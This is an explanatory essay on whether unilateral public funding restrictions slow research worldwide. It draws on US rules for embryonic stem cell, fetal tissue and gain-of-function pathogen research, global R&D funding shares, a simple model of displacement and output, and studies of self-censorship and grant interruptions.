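# Whether one government's funding restrictions can slow research that others still fund

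## What a public funding restriction is and how it could slow a field

A public funding restriction bars a government from paying for certain research but leaves the research legal if someone else pays. Governments have restricted funding for subjects such as human embryos, fetal tissue, dangerous pathogens and gun violence. Most of these restrictions are unilateral, meaning that one government adopts them without agreement from other governments or funders. Companies, charities, states and foreign governments can still fund the work, and some may spend more to fill the gap. Whether research then slows overall varies a good deal from field to field. The best-measured case is the United States limit, from 2001 to 2009, on funding for research on human embryonic stem cells (hESC), which scientists derive from early embryos and which can become any cell type.

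### Restrictions, prohibitions, cuts and conditions

On 22 January 2026 the US National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, stopped paying for research with human fetal tissue from elective abortions. NIH (2026) reported that it had supported 77 fetal tissue projects in fiscal year 2024. This is a simple example of a funding restriction. The agency will still pay for work with tissue from miscarriage or stillbirth, and the rule does not stop foundations or companies from funding the rest. Scientists with current grants keep the money and may move the freed funds to permitted work within the same project, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026).

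A legal prohibition forbids the research itself, whoever pays for it. Florida prohibits some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. *Enhanced potential pandemic pathogen research prohibited* (2023), in the Florida Statutes, bans research in the state that is reasonably likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. But a national ban leaves funders abroad free to support the research there. Germany has banned research on early embryos outside the body since 1990, while Britain, Japan and the United States allow it within limits, according to *International and national rules*, from the German science academy Leopoldina.

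General budget cuts reduce a funder's money without singling out a research subject. In 2013, automatic federal spending cuts, known as sequestration, removed 5 percent of the NIH budget, or $1.55 billion, and NIH had to spread the loss evenly across its programs. A grant condition changes the terms of the funding but not its subject or amount. For example, scientists with NIH money must make papers accepted by a journal on or after 1 July 2025 free to read on the day of publication, according to UCSC Library's *NIH Revised Public Access Policy Moved Up to July 1, 2025*.

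A condition that formally adds only a step to a funding application can still amount to a restriction. In 2019 the first Trump administration required an ethics board to review outside proposals that used fetal tissue from abortions. When the board met in 2020, it recommended withholding money from 13 of the 14 proposals it reviewed, according to Ropes & Gray. Such a rule counts as a funding restriction here because its effect on the pace of a field depends on how much work it stops.

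### Who pays for the world's research

How much one government can slow a field depends first on how much of the research it pays for. *Discovery* (2026), from NCSES, the statistical arm of the US National Science Foundation, puts world spending on research and development (R&D) at $3.48 trillion in 2024, the latest year with comparable figures. China accounts for 29.6 percent of that, the United States for 29.0, the European Union for 17.6 and Japan for 6.7. The OECD (2026) gives a larger total, perhaps $3.8 trillion, because it adds UNESCO projections for countries such as Brazil and India. The American share of that total is nearer 26 percent.

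Both sets of figures convert currencies by what money buys in each country. These purchasing-power figures put China's R&D spending in 2024 level with America's, but OECD statisticians note that at market exchange rates it was only about half as large. Purchasing power is the better guide to how much research is done, though the price comparisons behind it cover whole economies and may not reflect laboratory prices well. China's spending continued to grow in 2025, rising 8.2 percent to 3.93 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026).

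These shares change over decades. *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, puts the American share of the world's R&D at 69 percent in 1960 and 39 percent in 2000, when China's was 5 percent. Evidence about an American rule from the early 2000s therefore comes from a time when the United States had a much larger share than it has now.

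NCSES's *GERD for selected region, country, or economy, by performing sector* (2025), which breaks national totals down by who pays, shows that business pays for most R&D in every large economy with available figures. Governments therefore cannot withhold most of this money. Multiplying the government's share of a country's R&D spending by that country's share of the world total gives a rough estimate of how much of the world's research that government funds.

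| Country | Share of world R&D, 2024 | Paid for by business, 2022 | Paid for by government, 2022 | Government money as share of world R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29.0% | 70.0% | 18.1% | about 5.3% |
| China | 29.6% | 79.0% | 17.8% | about 5.3% |
| Japan | 6.7% | 78.5% | 15.1% | about 1.0% |
| South Korea | 4.7% | 76.3% | 22.6% | about 1.1% |
| United Kingdom | 3.3% (2023 spending) | 58.5% (2021) | 19.4% (2021) | about 0.6% |

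The last column mixes years, so its figures are useful only as orders of magnitude. Even the American and Chinese governments each fund only roughly one-twentieth of the world's R&D. A country's public funding also often comes from several levels of government. Local authorities supplied 66 percent of China's public spending on science and technology in 2025, according to Xinhua, so a restriction on central funds alone would leave most of that money unaffected. The European Union's governments budgeted €130.2 billion for R&D in the same year, according to Eurostat figures in Portugal Global's *EU R&D government allocations up by 61% in 10 years*, but each country controls its own budget.

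### Why one field can look nothing like the total

A government's share of all R&D funding is a poor guide to its share in any particular field, because governments and companies pay for different things. The US federal government supplies 19 percent of the country's R&D money, but NCSES estimates that it pays for 40 percent of basic research, 12 percent of experimental development and 55 percent of university research. A rule about early-stage biology in universities therefore affects a field in which the federal government is the main funder. In computing, companies spend more than the government does. American companies spent $65 billion on artificial intelligence R&D in 2023, while federal agencies committed about $11 billion to all computer and information sciences in fiscal year 2024.

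Countries also specialize. Pharmaceuticals account for 17 percent of business R&D in the United States and 4 percent in China, while electronics accounts for nearly four-fifths in Taiwan. This pattern can shift within ten years. ITIF's *Tracking R&D Leadership* (2026) compared company R&D in nine advanced sectors, adjusted for the size of each economy. American firms outspent Chinese firms in eight of the sectors in 2014 but had lost the lead in four of them by 2024.

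Scientific papers offer another way to see who pays for academic science. *Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding* (Miao, Larivière and colleagues, 2023) traced the grants that scientists acknowledge in their publications. American funders appeared in 25 percent of funded papers in 2009 and 17 percent in 2018, while Chinese funders went from 15 percent to more than 30 percent. This method counts papers, not money, so a small grant weighs as much as a large one. But it picks up money that crosses borders, which national R&D totals miss. Because of that money, an American funding rule can stop work in laboratories outside the United States. If the United States stopped funding science abroad, and every paper with such support disappeared, other countries would lose more than 10 percent of their papers on average.

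The share of funding that a restriction removes also depends on how broadly the field is defined. Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on a specialty and $6 billion a year on the discipline that includes it. If a government withdraws $60 million a year from the specialty, it removes 60 percent of the specialty's money but 1 percent of the discipline's. Which share is relevant depends on whether the result people care about can come only from the specialty or also from the rest of the discipline.

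### Four things that "slow" can mean

In the simplest sense, a funding restriction slows a field if the country that imposes it produces less of the restricted research than it otherwise would. People often mistakenly judge this by the country's share of world papers, which can fall even as its output grows. By NCSES's count, American scientists published about 428,000 articles in 2014 and 440,000 in 2024, but their share of the world's articles fell from roughly 20 percent to 12 percent because other countries' output grew faster.

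A funding restriction in one country lowers world output only if the lost work is not fully replaced elsewhere. Displacement, the movement of restricted work to another funder, institution or country, can leave world output nearly or completely unchanged even if national output falls steeply. The net slowdown is the loss that remains after any replacement by others.

"Slow" can also mean a later date for a given result, such as a first treatment or a first demonstration of a dangerous technique. This date is related to the field's total output, but one can change without much change in the other. If the leading laboratory for a result never used the restricted money, the result may arrive on time even as the rest of the field shrinks. A rule that removes only a few percent of a field's work can still delay a result if the lost work includes a step everyone else was waiting for.

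Finally, a rule may change which work scientists do without changing how much. The fetal tissue rule appears designed to do this, since grantees keep their money and move it to other methods, so total spending on the affected projects need not fall. NIH officials say they want to encourage alternatives such as organoids, which are small tissue models grown from cells. Whether progress on the original questions slows depends on how good the alternatives are, and scientists who use fetal tissue argue that the alternatives are not good enough for some questions about development.

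Which meaning of slowing a field matters depends on the purpose of the restriction. A government that only wants to keep its taxpayers from supporting the research succeeds once it stops funding it. But if it fears that the research could lead to an accident or a weapon, it needs researchers worldwide to produce less or to reach a given result later.

### An approximation

A short formula connects the rule to the world's output in a field:

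**proportional fall in world output ≈ e × s × b × (1 − r)**

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Share | The fraction of the world's spending on the field that comes from the restricting government | 0.4 |
| b | Reach | The fraction of that government's spending on the field that the rule stops, including work that scientists drop out of caution | 0.5 |
| r | Replacement | The fraction of the stopped spending that other funders make up; negative if they cut back too | 0.6 |
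| e | Output elasticity | The percentage change in research output that follows a one percent change in money | 0.7 |

Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on a hypothetical field. The restricting government supplies $400 million of it (s = 0.4), and its rule stops half of that, or $200 million (b = 0.5). Other funders at home and abroad replace $120 million (r = 0.6), so the field loses $80 million, or 8 percent of its money. With e = 0.7, output falls by 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 percent.

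Suppose a result was ten years away at the old pace. At 94.4 percent of that pace, it would take about 10.6 years (10 ÷ 0.944) and arrive about seven months late.

Because the terms are multiplied, the effect is small if any one of them is small. If s is 0.05, roughly the American government's share of all R&D, and the rest of the example is unchanged, the delay falls to less than one month. Replacement matters just as much. If no one replaces any of the stopped funding, output falls 14 percent and the result comes more than a year and a half late. If other funders become afraid and cut their own spending by a fifth of the stopped sum (r = −0.2), the delay is about two years. Governments that act together raise s and may also lower r, since fewer funders remain outside the rule, but how many governments are needed depends on the field.

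The delay is seven months only if the rule also lasts the whole ten years, and many rules do not last that long. The United States stopped funding research with fetal tissue from induced abortions in March 1988, resumed in 1993, restricted the funding again in 2019, relaxed the restrictions in 2021 and restricted it again in 2026. If the rule in the example ended after four years and research returned to its old pace at once, the delay would be under three months.

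The formula works best for small changes in funding, because an elasticity describes what happens near the current level of spending. The error is trivial for losses of a few percent, but the formula will probably understate the damage to a specialty that loses most of its money. With e = 0.7, it implies that a field that lost all its money would keep 30 percent of its output, which is absurd for research that needs laboratories and salaries.

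Replacement also varies over time. Foundations and foreign agencies have already committed their budgets when a rule appears, so r may start near zero and rise as they set up new programs. It may instead start high because of emergency giving and then fall. Government R&D budgets across OECD countries fell 4.1 percent after inflation in 2024, according to OECD statisticians, and governments with shrinking budgets have less to offer scientists who lose support elsewhere. A careful estimate would use a separate r for each year.

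A donor can match a grant within months, but some things research needs, such as an experienced group, take longer to replace. In the United States, the federal government is the main source of support for a quarter of full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health, according to NCSES. If a rule drives students away from a subject, fewer people may be able to use later funding. In that case r, which is measured in dollars, can be close to 1 even though the research has not recovered.

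### Measuring the effect of a rule

To estimate these quantities from a real case, researchers need to know what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. For example, if a restricted field goes from 100 papers a year to 110 after the rule, while a similar unrestricted field goes from 100 to 130, the estimated effect of the rule is a loss of 20 papers a year, even though the restricted field grew. This estimate depends on the assumption that the two fields would have grown alike without the rule. Researchers check whether the fields followed similar trends in the years before the rule, which would support the assumption but not prove it.

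Displacement causes a further difficulty when the comparison group is the same field in other countries. If ten papers' worth of work moves abroad, output might fall from 100 papers to 90 in the restricting country and rise from 100 to 110 in the comparison countries. A difference-in-differences estimate would then give an effect of −20 papers, although the world total is still 200. The estimate measures how far one country has fallen behind others, which can be large even when there is no net slowdown.

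## How much research a funding rule reaches

A funding restriction's reach (b) depends most directly on its wording, since a rule about three viruses stops less work than a rule about all microbes. Exemptions reduce reach. Vague wording and heavy penalties can increase it, because scientists may give up permitted work close to the boundary. Some rules also place duties on whole universities, which gives administrators a reason to be careful even about projects the government does not fund. The United States has restricted funding for gain-of-function research on pathogens twice, narrowly in 2014 and much more broadly since 2025.

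### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for certain research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause covered projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the respiratory route. It did not cover research on other pathogens. It also exempted tests of naturally occurring viruses, unless scientists expected the tests to have one of those effects.

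In November the U.S. Government (2014) clarified the limits in published answers to common questions. Flu surveillance, computer modeling and experiments that did not produce infectious virus generally remained eligible for funding. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research urgently necessary for public health or national security.

NIH first identified 18 projects that might include restricted experiments, but expected that number to change. It wrote to the lead scientists to ask how much of their work the pause covered, and later exempted some of the projects. The reach of the pause also depended on the type of funding. The government stopped the restricted work that it paid for under contracts, but only asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Those scientists had a practical reason to agree, since many would later need to ask the same agency for another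 grant.

The government also encouraged scientists without federal funding to join the pause, much as influenza researchers had adopted their own moratorium in 2012. Any work stopped by scientists without federal funding would lower replacement (r) rather than raise reach.

The government planned to finish its review and adopt a new policy in less than a year. Scientific American reported at the time that the freeze could be long, because the White House wanted to hear from two advisory bodies before deciding how to lift it. The process took three years, according to the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology.

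The 18 projects were probably a small part of a much larger field. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed about 7,000 papers in this area and found that about half had at least one author with an American affiliation. Even if each of the 18 projects had produced ten of those papers, they would account for only about 5 percent of the American total. The survey is weak evidence of the American share (s) of the restricted work, because it covers far more than that work. The American half also includes papers with only one American-affiliated author, even if another country paid for them.

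To estimate how much research the world lost, researchers would need to compare the affected laboratories with similar ones that the pause left alone, because project counts do not measure that loss. Eighteen projects is a small sample, and the exemptions make it smaller. The most natural comparison group would be scientists who did similar work with other funding, but the government had asked them to pause as well. If they did, a difference-in-differences estimate would understate the effect, since output would have fallen in both groups.

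### Executive Order 14292

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing federal agencies to suspend funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research" while the White House wrote a new policy. The order displaced a Biden administration policy that was due to take effect the next day, according to *Gain of Fiction*, a Think Global Health article critical of the order.

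NIH then searched its existing grants for projects that fit the order's definition. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. In a letter to the White House, NIH's deputy director flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Suspending all of these would have increased the number of affected awards about fivefold without any change to the order's text.

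The tuberculosis projects show how a definition can cover more than the research that most worries people. Scientists do not usually expect tuberculosis to cause a dangerous epidemic, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics (虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026, a Chinese translation of a news article from *Science*). NIH also stopped some projects on human antibodies against deadly viruses, although these projects did not use the viruses directly. The 2014 pause would have covered neither group.

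### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026 and released by the White House on 28 July, replaces the earlier federal policies on risky pathogen research. Unlike them, it does not start from a list of named pathogens. A "biological agent" can now be any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants, food, materials or the environment. This includes a large part of microbiology, so the limits on what the policy covers must come mostly from the rest of the definition.

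Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. First, it must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
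- making it more stable or better able to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a host population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences." One example in the policy is a surge in hospital admissions large enough to impair the health system. Harm to agriculture, trade, national security or the environment can also qualify, as can the spread of dangerous information.

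The policy prohibits federal funding for this research and makes funding for three related categories either forbidden or conditional.

| Category | What it covers | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Research that meets both conditions | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Research that could potentially lead to one of the seven outcomes, with the same serious consequences | Possible after independent review |
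| Research involving countries or entities of concern | Any life sciences research in a listed country, or abroad by a listed institution or person | Prohibited |
| Other risky international research | Research that could threaten health or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Possible after a risk assessment |

The boundary between the first two categories depends on how likely an outcome is. Dangerous research carries a "substantial risk" of the outcome, while potentially dangerous research "could potentially" lead to it. The policy explains that "potential" means a likelihood experts would consider more than trivial, which excludes outcomes technically possible but highly unlikely. It gives no percentages, so two careful committees could put the same project in different categories.

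A potentially dangerous project also needs a research plan showing how the scientists will change it so that it never becomes dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy makes potentially dangerous research eligible for funding after review, but its definitions say that the plan is not a way to allow even this research. Agencies could reconcile the two passages by treating the plan as a way to move a project out of both the dangerous and potentially dangerous categories. They could also read the passages more strictly and reject almost anything that needs a plan.

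Exemptions narrow the policy's reach. Purely computational work remains eligible unless it involves an entity of concern, but the policy applies if a proposal includes using the results to make or alter an organism. The policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products or defenses against biological weapons. However, a medical purpose does not automatically exempt a project from the definition of dangerous research. Its possible contribution to treatments is weighed against the possible harm.

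### From application to penalty

Before applying for federal life sciences funding, each lead scientist must decide whether the proposal is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The scientist must then confirm the answer in a written statement called an attestation. A designated official at the university or company must certify the application, and the institution must separately attest that the proposal was evaluated correctly. These requirements also apply to research with no obvious connection to dangerous pathogens.

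If a proposal may fall into either category, the scientist works with an institutional committee of at least five life sciences experts to write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. If an agency then considers funding the proposal, the scientist and committee must write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The agency checks the scientist's attestation and looks for risky projects the applicant missed.

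A potentially dangerous project next goes to a single review body that serves all federal agencies. Its members must have expertise in fields such as molecular biology, biosafety, public health and law enforcement, and it must publish their names. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days for urgent work on a declared emergency or national security. It is independent of the agency that wants to fund the project, but federal agencies establish it and government officials can sit on it. The funding agency makes the final decision.

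Scientists must keep evaluating their work after they receive the money. If a project turns into potentially dangerous research, they should halt it and inform the agency. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Each year, the review body may also audit up to a quarter of all negative attestations, which are statements that a project does not fall under the definitions.

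Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government may treat one scientist's violation as a violation by the employer. Failing to recognize and report unexpected dangerous research can also lead to these penalties, even if the person did not lie. Because the policy makes compliance material to federal payments, a false statement could expose a grantee to a claim under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government.

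Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must check all their life sciences research, including research that others fund, against the pathogen policy's definitions. Each year, they must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research to their main federal funder. The policy strongly encourages them to stop the dangerous work but does not forbid them to do it with private money. During the stem cell restrictions of the 2000s, universities could build separate laboratories for work that federal money did not support, but under the pathogen policy a separate building would not remove the duty to report.

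Even an institution with no federal money has some reason to follow the rules. The policy encourages it to adopt equivalent oversight, and under its terms, not doing so may affect the institution's later eligibility for federal funds and contracts. This could influence a small company that hopes to win a government contract, but would probably matter less to a foundation-supported institute that never intends to apply for one.

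The policy does not make privately funded research illegal. The U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that "additional statutory action is required" to stop American organizations from conducting or funding any such research. The policy assigns a working group to explore regulations or laws for privately funded work. Florida already has such a law.

### Guidance since July 2026

The policy leaves many practical questions to the agencies that fund research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued the day the policy was released, keeps every project that NIH flagged in 2025 on hold until agencies have published guidance and the review body is in place. Cobb (2026) interprets the rules the same way in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, a summary for a federation of American biology societies.

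The policy gives agencies 180 days to publish guidance in one section and 120 days in another. NIH uses the 120-day figure. Counting from the policy's release, agencies had until 26 October to create the review body and, under the 120-day deadline, until 25 November to issue guidance. It is unclear whether they met those dates. The 40 projects that NIH suspended in 2025 were still on hold when 虎嗅网 published its translation in September, and NIH had suspended at least several more.

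This waiting period increases the rule's reach. Until the new system exists, projects that might pass review stay suspended along with those that would fail.

In August NIH proposed another set of rules that could affect many of the same laboratories. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sought opinions on a new biosafety policy until 19 October. This proposal is separate from the guidance that the July policy requires. NIH's current biosafety guidelines cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft would extend them to research with known or potential biohazards more generally, including unmodified microbes that cause disease in humans, according to NIH's comparison of the two versions. Institutions would still have to comply as a condition of NIH support. NIH says that it also wants to remove red tape for low-risk research, so the draft could bring more research under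 safety rules without stopping more of it.

### The dispute over the policy's breadth

Supporters of the 2026 policy argue that some experiments could endanger so many people that taxpayers should not fund them. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presents the policy as the first explicit government-wide prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research, and as fulfilling a promise to make oversight strong and transparent. According to 虎嗅网, he has also argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies should not grade their own work. This is a reasonable argument for an outside review body, because an agency that has already decided a project is scientifically valuable may be too willing to accept its risks.

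There is also a case for replacing the list of pathogens with a definition based on outcomes. A list can miss a microbe that was harmless until someone altered it, and scientists can avoid the rule by choosing a closely related, unlisted organism. A definition based on outcomes does not have these gaps, but people must predict an experiment's outcomes before they know whether the rule applies.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports oversight but objects to this policy's broad definitions. It considers the distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous and expects the policy to stop work that would help the country respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, that the government should instead invest in safer facilities and better training (*Feds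 shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, goes further and believes that the administration intends to discourage infectious disease research in general. She also points out that scientists cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. This unpredictability is a serious problem for a system of written attestations, but supporters could also cite it to argue for more oversight, because a scientist who cannot predict a result cannot promise it will be safe.

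People can agree that the government should restrict the most dangerous research and still think this rule restricts the wrong projects. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter controls, gave cautious support to the 2025 executive order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked. Other experts were already worried that its vague wording would cover low-risk studies. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch now says the ways agencies could apply the 2026 policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive." If he is right, no one can estimate the policy's reach from its text alone. Much of it will depend on the guidance and the review body's first decisions.

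### Why scientists may avoid permitted work

Penalties can discourage research that a funding rule doesn't prohibit. Suppose a scientist receives $1 million a year in federal grants, of which $100,000 supports a project close to the limit of what the rule allows. Dropping the project would cost $500,000 over five years. Losing all federal funding for the same period would cost $5 million, ten times as much. If the scientist cares only about the money, it makes sense to drop the project once the chance of that penalty exceeds 10 percent.

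The university has even more to lose. If it receives $200 million a year in federal life sciences money, a five-year exclusion would cost it $1 billion, or 2,000 times the value of the project. Its administrators would have a financial reason to stop the project if they thought the chance of exclusion was above 0.05 percent. They might therefore oppose work that the scientist would be willing to continue.

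These thresholds assume the maximum penalty, which agencies may rarely or never impose. Scientists also care about more than money, and the policy lets them declare a project potentially dangerous and ask for review instead of dropping it. Review requires paperwork and perhaps several months, and the review body may still reject the project. If many scientists declare low-risk projects to protect themselves, the body could also develop a long backlog. Clear guidance with examples of permitted research would reduce this caution without weakening the prohibition.

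### A test of caution in economics

This kind of caution is hard to measure because scientists do not usually publish lists of the projects they decided against, but economics provides some indirect evidence. *Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examines how economists reacted in early 2025 after news reports that federal agencies were screening research against lists of words such as "women," "diversity" and "climate crisis." The lists did not ban these words outright, and they did not directly apply to working papers, which economists post online before journals review them. If economists changed those papers anyway, they went further than the rules required.

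The study covers 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Rohner and colleagues counted a paper as highly exposed if at least half of its authors worked at American universities that got an above-median share of their R&D money from the federal government. Many of the 197 flagged terms have technical meanings in economics, where "equity" can mean company shares and "bias" can be a statistical problem. The researchers therefore used a language model to classify whether each flagged word in a paper's abstract concerned gender, race or the environment.

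The researchers then compared 7,621 highly exposed papers with 7,401 less exposed American papers, using a difference-in-differences method. After the start of 2025, the share of papers that used a flagged word in one of the three contexts fell by 2.7 percentage points in the highly exposed group relative to the less exposed group. That is roughly a quarter of the share across the whole study, where about 11 percent of papers used a flagged word this way. If federal pressure had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in forty.

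A comparison with British papers showed a similar fall of 3.0 points, though with less statistical certainty. Papers from the less exposed American universities did not change relative to British papers. This pattern is what one would expect if dependence on federal money caused the response. The two groups of American papers had also followed similar trends before 2025.

Direct loss of grants does not seem to explain the result. Only 17.7 percent of the American papers acknowledged federal funding, and the decline in flagged words remained when Rohner and colleagues excluded those papers. It also remained when they accounted for universities that had closed diversity offices or taken similar steps. The use of flagged words did not fall further after a university announced a hiring freeze or layoffs. The researchers favor self-censorship as the explanation, though they cannot rule out informal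 pressure from university administrators.

The estimate is less secure when the researchers follow individual economists. When they classify each economist by the university where that person worked before 2025, the fall is only 1.2 points and could easily be due to chance. It returns to 2.7 points when they classify the economist's papers by the universities of the whole team. But economists choose their coauthors, so this second comparison is weaker evidence that a fixed exposure to federal money made the same person more cautious. The researchers found little sign that economists had changed their teams in response, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

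It is also uncertain how much research economists gave up and how much they just described in other words. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, but that part of the estimate is not statistically significant on its own. Highly exposed economists used fewer of the flagged environmental words but wrote about the environment about as often as their less exposed American colleagues, so a count of flagged words would overstate the loss of environmental research. Their total output did not fall relative to their colleagues' either.

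If economists at all American universities became equally cautious, the comparison between universities would also not show that caution. The word lists appeared alongside executive orders and large grant cancellations, so economists may have been responding to the cancellations more than to vague wording. The National Science Foundation had reportedly canceled or suspended 1,996 grants by January 2026.

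The size of the effect can't be applied directly to pathogen research. An economist can remove a word from an abstract in a minute, while a microbiologist may need new equipment, approvals and staff to change subject. But the pathogen policy carries possible penalties for individual mistakes, which the word lists did not. Papers with no acknowledged federal support also showed the response, which is the more useful finding for other fields. If the same thing happens with pathogens, the restricted work will also lose some private and foundation money, and r will be lower than those funders' willingness to pay would suggest.

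## How much output falls when public money is withdrawn

When a rule cuts off a tenth of a field's money, the share of research it stops depends on the output elasticity (e) and may not be a tenth. Most of the evidence on e comes from late grants, budget cuts and canceled projects, and it supports a wide range of values.

### What a grant pays for

Most of the money in a biomedical grant goes to staff. NIH's most common research grant, the R01, supports a project for four or five years, after which the lead scientist can apply to renew it. Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, used payment records from 31 American universities to see how laboratories spend grant money. The median laboratory with a single R01 had four paid members and spent $17,100 a month from its NIH grants, not counting university overheads. Median monthly spending was $13,900 on staff and $900 on suppliers. Six lead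 scientists interviewed for *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) named laboratory animals as the only major cost besides staff.

Some effects of losing a grant appear much sooner than others. Salaries may stop within weeks, but papers can keep appearing for a year or more because scientists still have finished experiments to write up. A drug that draws on the research may be decades away. Someone who counted papers in the first year could therefore conclude that e is close to zero even if the laboratory no longer had any staff.

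### Laboratories whose money came late

NIH sometimes renews a grant weeks or months after the old one runs out. Tham compared laboratories that waited more than 30 days for a renewal with those that waited less. NIH eventually renewed every grant in the comparison, so the study measures the effect of late funding, which should be milder than the effect of losing it permanently.

Tham compared 72 interrupted renewals with 284 uninterrupted ones among laboratories with one R01 grant. At the worst point, the interrupted laboratories spent 96 percent less than the others. Over the 16 months from three months before the old grant expired to a year after, they spent 52 percent less. Part of that gap is probably because the uninterrupted laboratories began spending their new grants early.

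Laboratories with several R01s kept their total spending steady. In the month after a grant expired, they paid 22 percent fewer employees from NIH grants than similar uninterrupted laboratories did. The gap was 87 percent for laboratories with only one R01. Some employees no longer paid from NIH grants may have stayed on with university money, which the payment records do not include. But a university administrator told Tham that university money was harder to get for salaries than for other costs.

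Tham also tested for an effect on papers in a larger sample of 10,890 renewals in laboratories with one R01. The estimated change was almost exactly zero, give or take about 3 percent. Tham does not treat this as proof that interruptions are harmless. Scientists can write and plan while they wait, universities may cover some costs, and journals take varying amounts of time to publish, which spreads any loss over several years. A laboratory that never gets its money back would eventually run out of finished experiments to publish.

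### Staff who do not come back

Even a short gap in funding can end a research career. Tham and colleagues linked university payrolls to American tax records for about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that each had a single R01 grant. They used difference-in-differences to compare people in laboratories whose funding was interrupted with people in laboratories whose grants were renewed on time.

After an interruption in funding, people were 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, a rise of about 40 percent. The effect lasted at least five years. About half of the people affected had left the country, and 87 percent published less than before. The rise was largest among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, at 6.1 points. Tham and colleagues found no effect on the employment of faculty, who usually have longer contracts, or of people in laboratories with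 several R01 grants.

Funding gaps longer than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. One lead scientist said a technician had taken another job by the time the renewal came through. If people start looking for other work as soon as their funding becomes uncertain, restoring the money later will not bring all of them back.

These figures measure lost careers more directly than lost research. A laboratory can hire a new postdoctoral researcher once its grant resumes, so the field loses the time needed to find and train that person, plus any skills that only the previous researcher had. Three people in 100 is also a small part of the workforce. A restriction with no end date would probably drive out more people, but a study of temporary gaps cannot show how many.

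There is also some evidence that scientists can recover. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compares junior scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant with those who narrowly won one. The near misses received an average of $0.29 million less from NIH over the next five years, but the difference disappeared in the following five, and they went on to perform better than the narrow winners. However, those scientists could propose the same research again in the next round, which a funding restriction prevents for as long as it lasts.

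Projects can also be slow to restart, and the delay can spread to other laboratories. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Cancer Researchers in 2020* reports that researchers at a large British institute expected the pandemic closures to delay their own advances by six months. They expected major advances for patients to come nearly a year and a half late, because research projects depend on each other.

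### If NIH had been 40 percent smaller

NIH uses reviewers' scores to decide which grant applications to fund. In 2025, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat used those scores to identify the bottom 40 percent of the grants NIH awarded from 1980 to 2007, which it probably would not have awarded with a budget 40 percent smaller. They then looked for links between these "at-risk" grants and the patents on 557 drugs that American regulators approved from 2000 to 2023, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*.

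The result depends heavily on what counts as a connection between a drug and at-risk research. In Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025), 14 drugs had a patent that directly acknowledged an at-risk grant. For 286 drugs, or 51 percent, a patent cited at least one paper that such a grant had supported. For 65 drugs, or 12 percent, at least a quarter of a patent's citations were to at-risk research.

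The 51 percent figure is less surprising than it sounds, because a patent can cite many papers. Suppose a patent cites five NIH-supported papers, and each has a 40 percent chance of coming from an at-risk grant. The chance that at least one came from such a grant is 92 percent (1 − 0.6⁵), even if none of the five mattered much to the drug. The economists acknowledge that a citation does not prove the drug depended on the research.

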